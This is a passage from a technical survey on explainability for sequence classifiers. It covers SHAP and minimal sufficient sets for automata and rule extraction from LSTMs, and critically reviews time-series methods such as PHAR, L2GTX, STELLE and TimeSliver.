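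For aacb, a set of letters guarantees acceptance if it contains the b and at least one a. Exactly the same sets make the automaton accept when c's fill the other positions, so the corrected scores equal the SHAP scores with baseline cccc: 1/6, 1/6, 0 and 2/3. This agreement depends on the baseline. With baseline bbbb, SHAP gives the final b a score of 0 although it is relevant.

The corrected scores are at least as hard to compute as the usual ones, according to *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. The counting method in the table above still works for a small automaton if it tracks the set of states the automaton could be in, instead of a single state. Three states form only seven non-empty sets, but each additional state roughly doubles the number.

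### Minimal sets that guarantee the verdict

The minimal sets can themselves serve as explanations. Cuartas Granada and colleagues find one by trying to free each letter in turn. On aacb, freeing the first a leaves the pattern #acb, and the automaton accepts every string that matches it, so that letter stays free. Freeing the second a too would allow bbcb, which the automaton rejects, so the second a stays fixed. The c can also be freed, but the b must stay fixed, which gives #a#b. Trying the second a first gives a##b instead. For a deterministic automaton with m states and a string of n letters, this takes time proportional to at most m · n² times the size of the alphabet.

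The algorithm also looks for minimal sets of letters that can change the verdict if they are free to vary. For aacb, these sets are the b alone and the two a's together. Each set that guarantees the verdict must contain at least one letter from each set that can change it. The algorithm uses this relationship to find all the sets of both kinds, though there may be exponentially many.

Minimal sets can be small even when the automaton is huge. A deterministic automaton needs at least 2ⁿ states to recognise the strings over a and b whose n-th letter from the end is an a. Yet for any string of at least n letters, that single letter explains why the automaton accepts or rejects it.

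The strings in the experiments included network traffic, 810 DNA sequences averaging 1,246 letters, and paths through mazes. Searches that finished took about 20 seconds on average, but about 1,000 maze problems reached the ten-minute limit. The minimal sets that guaranteed a verdict averaged 11 symbols. Cuartas Granada and colleagues tested only the method's speed, not whether people find the sets helpful.

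They summarise many minimal sets by scoring each letter by the share of sets that contain it. The letters of aacb get 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 1. This measure can undervalue a letter that is sufficient alone, although they call it unbiased. In one maze, the automaton rejects every path of 13 moves that ends with a step to the right. That last step is by itself one of eight minimal sets, so it scores 0.125. The eleventh move scores 0.625 because it appears in five sets, even though each of them also needs another move. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest giving more weight to smaller sets, which would raise the last step's score.

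The guarantee holds only for the automaton. The narrow network rejects accb, even though that string matches a##b. A single disagreement between the network and the automaton can invalidate a minimal set, but may change a SHAP value only slightly. However, minimal sets are easier to check. Running the network on the nine strings that match a##b would expose the error and give L* a counterexample.

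## Building global rules from local attributions

The methods in the previous two sections add scores to an extracted automaton. Other researchers start by scoring the parts of many separate inputs, then combine the parts that repeatedly score highly into rules or summaries for the whole network. Because it requires no automaton, this approach is attractive for text and time series, where automata extraction works least well.

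### Phrases from an LSTM

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, split an LSTM's output into one contribution per word. The LSTM's score for class k is Wₖ · h_T, where Wₖ is a vector of weights and h_T = o_T tanh(c_T) is the final hidden state. Because the cell state starts at zero, tanh(c_T) is the sum of its changes from word to word. The contribution of word t is therefore

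Wₖ · [ o_T (tanh(cₜ) − tanh(cₜ₋₁)) ],

and the contributions of all the words add up to the score. A word keeps its credit here even if a later forget gate erases what it wrote. In a second version, Murdoch and Szlam credit each word only with the content that survives to the end of the text.

They then averaged each phrase's contributions over its occurrences in the training texts and ranked the phrases that consistently favoured one class. Anyone can classify a text by hand by going down this list to the first phrase that appears in the text and choosing that phrase's class. On reviews, this classifier was roughly ten percentage points less accurate than the LSTM. Lists made from gradients did much worse, so the quality of the rules depended heavily on the scores used to build them.

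In the running example, the narrow network accepts a string exactly when it contains ab or acb, so a list of those two phrases reproduces its behavior on strings of any length. The three-state automaton also accepts accb, acccb and so on, so no finite list of phrases reproduces its behavior.

### Interval rules from SHAP and LIME

Time series have no words to collect, so a rule has to specify ranges of values at particular times. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, build such a rule for each series:

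1. Score every time step with SHAP or LIME, and keep the steps whose scores, ignoring their signs, exceed a threshold.
2. Make thousands of copies of the series in which the kept steps take random values near their actual ones, and run the network on each copy.
3. For each kept step, find an interval of values that preserves the predicted class. The rule predicts this class for any series that lies within all the intervals.
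4. Measure the rule's **coverage**, the share of test series that satisfy it, and its **confidence**, the share of those series to which the network gives the predicted class.

Suppose a network reports a fault whenever a reading exceeds 0.5. The reading is 0.8, and random values are drawn from up to 0.4 either side of it. The interval of values that trigger a fault report would run from 0.5 to 1.2. The lower limit is the network's threshold, but the upper limit is only the top of the sampling range.

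Mozolewski and colleagues consider two-sided intervals an advantage over the one-sided limits that Anchors often produces. Their example of a recorded heartbeat gives some reason to doubt this. The SHAP rule restricts step 22 to values from 0.15 to 0.97, and the LIME rule restricts it to values from 0.20 to 0.93. Both intervals are centred near 0.56, as they would be if the search range had set the limits.

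SHAP and LIME often highlight different time steps in the same series, so PHAR offers six ways to merge their rules, with or without a rule from Anchors. Mozolewski and colleagues tested these methods on 43 datasets with networks that combine convolutional and LSTM layers. The table gives medians. Not every method ran on every dataset, so small differences mean little.

| Merging method | What it keeps | Conditions per rule | Confidence | Coverage | Series with a rule |
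|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | one explainer's rule | 22.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 94% |
| Union | every condition from any rule | 42.6 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 100% |
| Intersection | steps that appear in all the rules | 5.8 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Weighted | steps with enough weighted votes | 22.7 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 94% |
| Best | the single rule with the best score | 28.4 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Lasso | conditions that a sparse regression retains | 6.7 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 100% |
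| Global lasso | the same, for all series at once | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 47% |

A union makes a rule narrower, because a series must then meet every condition. Lasso offers the best compromise, with high confidence and about seven conditions. But PHAR tunes its thresholds on the same test series it uses to measure the rules, so all these figures are probably too favourable. The "best" method can also choose rules by their confidence on those series, which helps to explain its confidence of 0.97.

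Anchors had higher median coverage (0.20) than LIME (0.12) or SHAP (0.09) on the ten datasets where all three explainers ran. This direct comparison doesn't support the abstract's claim that PHAR achieves "broader instance coverage" than Anchors. Anchors also needed only about two conditions per rule, compared with 13 for LIME and seven for SHAP. SHAP's median confidence was somewhat higher, at 0.94 against 0.88 for the other two, but with so few datasets this could easily be chance.

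The heartbeat example also shows that a rule can have perfect confidence while covering only one heartbeat. The SHAP rule has 14 conditions and the LIME rule has 36, and step 22 is the only step they share. Both have a confidence of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.02, so each covers one of the 50 heartbeats in the test set, presumably the one it was built to explain. The Anchors rule has two conditions, covers ten heartbeats and is right about nine. All the merged rules shown for this heartbeat again cover only one.

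### Summaries of events

L2GTX, by Mekonnen and colleagues, describes each class by typical events, such as a rise or a peak at a certain time. It starts with a sample of 15 or 30 series per class. For each series, it fits a linear model to altered copies, as LIME does, but the model's inputs are counts of events. To get these counts, L2GTX finds all the rises, falls, peaks and dips in the copies, groups similar ones into clusters, and counts the events from each cluster in every copy. The model's coefficients are the local importance scores.

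L2GTX then merges similar clusters from different series. If Mᵢⱼ is the importance of merged cluster j in series i, the cluster's global importance is

Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |Mᵢⱼ| ).

Next, L2GTX picks representative series one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most importance not yet covered. Suppose a peak has importance 3, a rise 2 and a dip 1. A series with the peak and the rise adds 5, so it is picked before a series with the peak and the dip, which adds 4. Once the first series is selected, the second adds only 1, for the dip. Finally, L2GTX reports the mean and standard deviation of each cluster's times, durations or values.

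Mekonnen and colleagues tested L2GTX on six datasets and two kinds of network, one with an LSTM. They report "global faithfulness" between 0.50 and 0.83, and it barely changed with how strongly they merged the clusters. But this score is the average fit (R²) of the local linear models on the selected series. It doesn't use the final summary, so a bad merge could lower it only by changing which series were selected.

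The summary isn't a classifier either, so one can't calculate its fidelity by running it on new series. Averaging may even produce events that never happen. For example, if a cluster contains peaks at steps 10 and 50, the summary places a peak at step 30, plus or minus 20.

On spectra of coffee beans, the region between steps 210 and 240 was important for both networks. The summaries emphasised high peaks for Robusta, and lower peaks together with dips for Arabica. Mekonnen and colleagues note that this matches earlier spectroscopy. The match makes the summaries plausible, but a summary of the data made without any network might look much the same.

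### One symbolic layer for both explanations

Some researchers avoid translating scores into rules by building a new network around readable symbols. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) uses signal temporal logic, a language for describing how measurements change. One formula might be that a sensor reaches at least 25 at some point between steps 30 and 40. Each formula also has a numerical margin. In this example, the margin is 2 if the sensor peaks at 27 during that period and −1 if it peaks at 24. For a formula about what always holds during a period, the margin is the smallest of the margins at each step instead of the largest.

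The model STELLE starts with a varied set of randomly generated formulas. For each series, it calculates how closely the series matches every formula and how unusual that degree of match would be in other classes. A small neural network chooses the class from these numbers. For a local explanation, STELLE applies integrated gradients to the formulas' values, keeps the most relevant formulas and joins them with "and". For a global explanation, it chooses a small set of formulas that covers as many of a class's training series as possible and joins them with "or".

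The table shows the average number of symbols in the simplified formulas on three datasets. Recall is the share of a class's series that satisfy that class's global formula.

| Dataset | Symbols in a local formula, correct predictions | Symbols in a global formula | Recall of global formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERing (hand gestures) | 3.8 | 8.7 | 67% |
| BasicMotions (physical activities) | 9.1 | 30.2 | 50% |
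| Epilepsy (movement recordings) | 9.2 | 101.8 | 75% |

The local formulas are short enough to read, but a formula with about 100 symbols is hardly easier to understand than a large automaton. STELLE is also less accurate than several standard methods, with an average accuracy of 0.64 over ten datasets compared with 0.76 or more for those methods.

After STELLE chooses which formulas to display, it adjusts their thresholds and sometimes negates them so that they separate the classes better. The displayed formulas are therefore not exactly the ones its network used. Ferfoglia and colleagues report that every local formula separated its series perfectly from the other classes, but this is partly due to the adjustment. They also build the global formulas from the true labels rather than the model's predictions, to avoid including the model's biases. Anyone who wants to find those biases needs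 global formulas built from the predictions.

Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, use a simpler symbolic layer. They sort each reading into a bin according to its size and calculate the share of readings in each bin for every short window of the series. In parallel, a convolutional layer computes a vector of learned features for each window. If Zₖᵢ is the share of bin i in window k and Qₖⱼ is the window's j-th feature, the model combines them as

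Pᵢⱼ = Σₖ Zₖᵢ Qₖⱼ,

and a linear layer chooses the class from P. Because every step after the windows is a sum, one can calculate exactly how much each window contributes to the output. The published scores rescale these contributions and separate positive from negative ones, however, so they no longer add up to the output.

TimeSliver seems to lose little accuracy. It averaged 75.6 per cent on 26 datasets, against 74.3 per cent for the next best methods, although it was clearly behind on audio. On four artificial datasets with planted patterns, its scores identified the important steps almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94 to 0.99. When Pandey and colleagues replaced the bins with the raw readings, the scores became 17 per cent worse on average, while accuracy stayed about the same. Comparisons with other explainers are less clear, because most of the other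 explainers were applied to a different network, which may have used the patterns differently.

Like the Diversity LSTM, both models are new networks and can't explain an existing one.

### Do the rules inherit the scores' errors?

On the same four datasets, KernelSHAP scored 0.12 to 0.37 and LIME 0.10 to 0.36, barely above the 0.08 to 0.35 for random scores. PHAR starts from these two methods. A version of LIME that works on whole segments scored 0.76 on the one dataset where it could run, compared with 0.26 for ordinary LIME, so segments might be a better basis for rules.

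A rule's confidence can show that the scores missed a necessary letter, but not that they included an unnecessary one. Occlusion gives only the b of aacb a score above zero. A rule that fixes only this letter covers 27 of the 81 strings of length four. The automaton accepts 19 of them, and the resulting confidence of 0.70 shows that a condition is missing. If scores are ranked by absolute value, as in PHAR, SHAP with random letters ranks the b, the first a and the c highest. A rule that fixes these three letters covers only three strings, all of which the automaton accepts. Without the unnecessary c, the rule would cover nine strings and still have a confidence of 1. Both necessary and unnecessary conditions lower coverage, so a rule's coverage and confidence alone don't show whether it contains an unnecessary one.

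PHAR's random changes could in principle show that a step doesn't matter, since the class would stay the same throughout the search range. The rule would still restrict that step to an interval as wide as the range, needlessly excluding series whose value there falls outside it.

Merging rules doesn't remove this problem, because a merged rule contains only steps that at least one explainer selected. Union keeps every explainer's errors, while intersection removes errors made by only one explainer but also drops relevant steps that only one found. In the heartbeat example, the intersection of the SHAP and LIME rules would be a single condition on step 22. Lasso selects conditions that help predict the class across the data, which may not be the ones the network uses. Merged rules therefore reflect the explainers and the data as well as the network. Measuring confidence against the network's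 predictions keeps the rules tied to its behaviour, but only on the series they cover.

Using importance scores to prune features can change the model that the rules describe. In an earlier study of tabular data, *Integration of local and global features explanation with global rules extraction*, Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi (2022) ranked the 30 features of a breast-cancer dataset, removed the least important ones, retrained the network and then extracted rules. Fidelity was 0.91 without pruning, 0.94 when the ranking came from averaged local scores, and 0.98 when it came from a method that ranks features globally. On a test set of about 114 tumours, this means the rules matched their network on roughly three and eight more tumours than without pruning. More importantly, the improved rules describe the retrained network, which is easier to summarise because it has fewer inputs.

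Contreras and colleagues also combined the local and global rankings, which produced rules that used only one feature, the most severe indentations in a cell's outline. These rules had a fidelity of 0.92. But when they removed this feature from the original data and retrained the network, its accuracy fell only from 96 to 95 per cent. Other measurements contain much of the same information, so even a very faithful rule can use a feature that the original network hardly needed. They conclude that different rule sets can be equally valid, which is true of the rules' predictions but not necessarily of the rules as explanations.

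### Order and memory

Counting important items loses their order, so it can't distinguish aacb from bcaa. A classifier that used only letter counts could correctly classify at most 64 of the 81 strings of length four, compared with 48 for one that always rejects.

Counting short windows helps only when the relevant letters are close together. The strings cacbc and cbcac contain the same four pairs of neighbouring letters (ca, ac, cb and bc), but only the first has a b after an a. Basic TimeSliver has this limitation, and Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that its sum loses the order of the windows. For tasks that depend on order, they add a code for each position to the convolutional layer's input.

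Position codes don't fully solve the problem, because the model still adds up one contribution per window. If each window is a single letter, for example, the model can't accept abcc and ccab while rejecting acac and cbcb. The two pairs have the same letters in each position, so they get the same total score however the letters and positions are scored. No threshold can then have both accepted strings above it and both rejected strings below it. Longer windows don't remove the problem, because putting more c's between the letters recreates it.

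Pandey and colleagues report that TimeSliver came within 1 per cent of other networks on an artificial task in which separate segments had a multiplicative effect. This doesn't contradict the argument, because a sum can represent some products. For example, adding the logarithms of two positive quantities is enough to tell whether their product exceeds a certain value.

The other methods represent time in different ways. PHAR ties every condition to a numbered time step, so its rules work best when the series are aligned in time. L2GTX's event clusters distinguish early peaks from late ones, but its linear models can't express that a peak has to come before a dip, whenever the two occur.

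The temporal logic formula "at some point there is an a, and at some later point a b" describes the language of the three-state automaton exactly. STELLE would still need a suitable formula in its random set, and its network would have to rely on that formula.

Even temporal logic can't replace every automaton. A two-state automaton can determine whether a string of any length contains an odd number of a's by switching state at each a. Standard linear temporal logic has no formula for this, because its operators can express that something happens, or happens before something else, but can't keep switching between two states.
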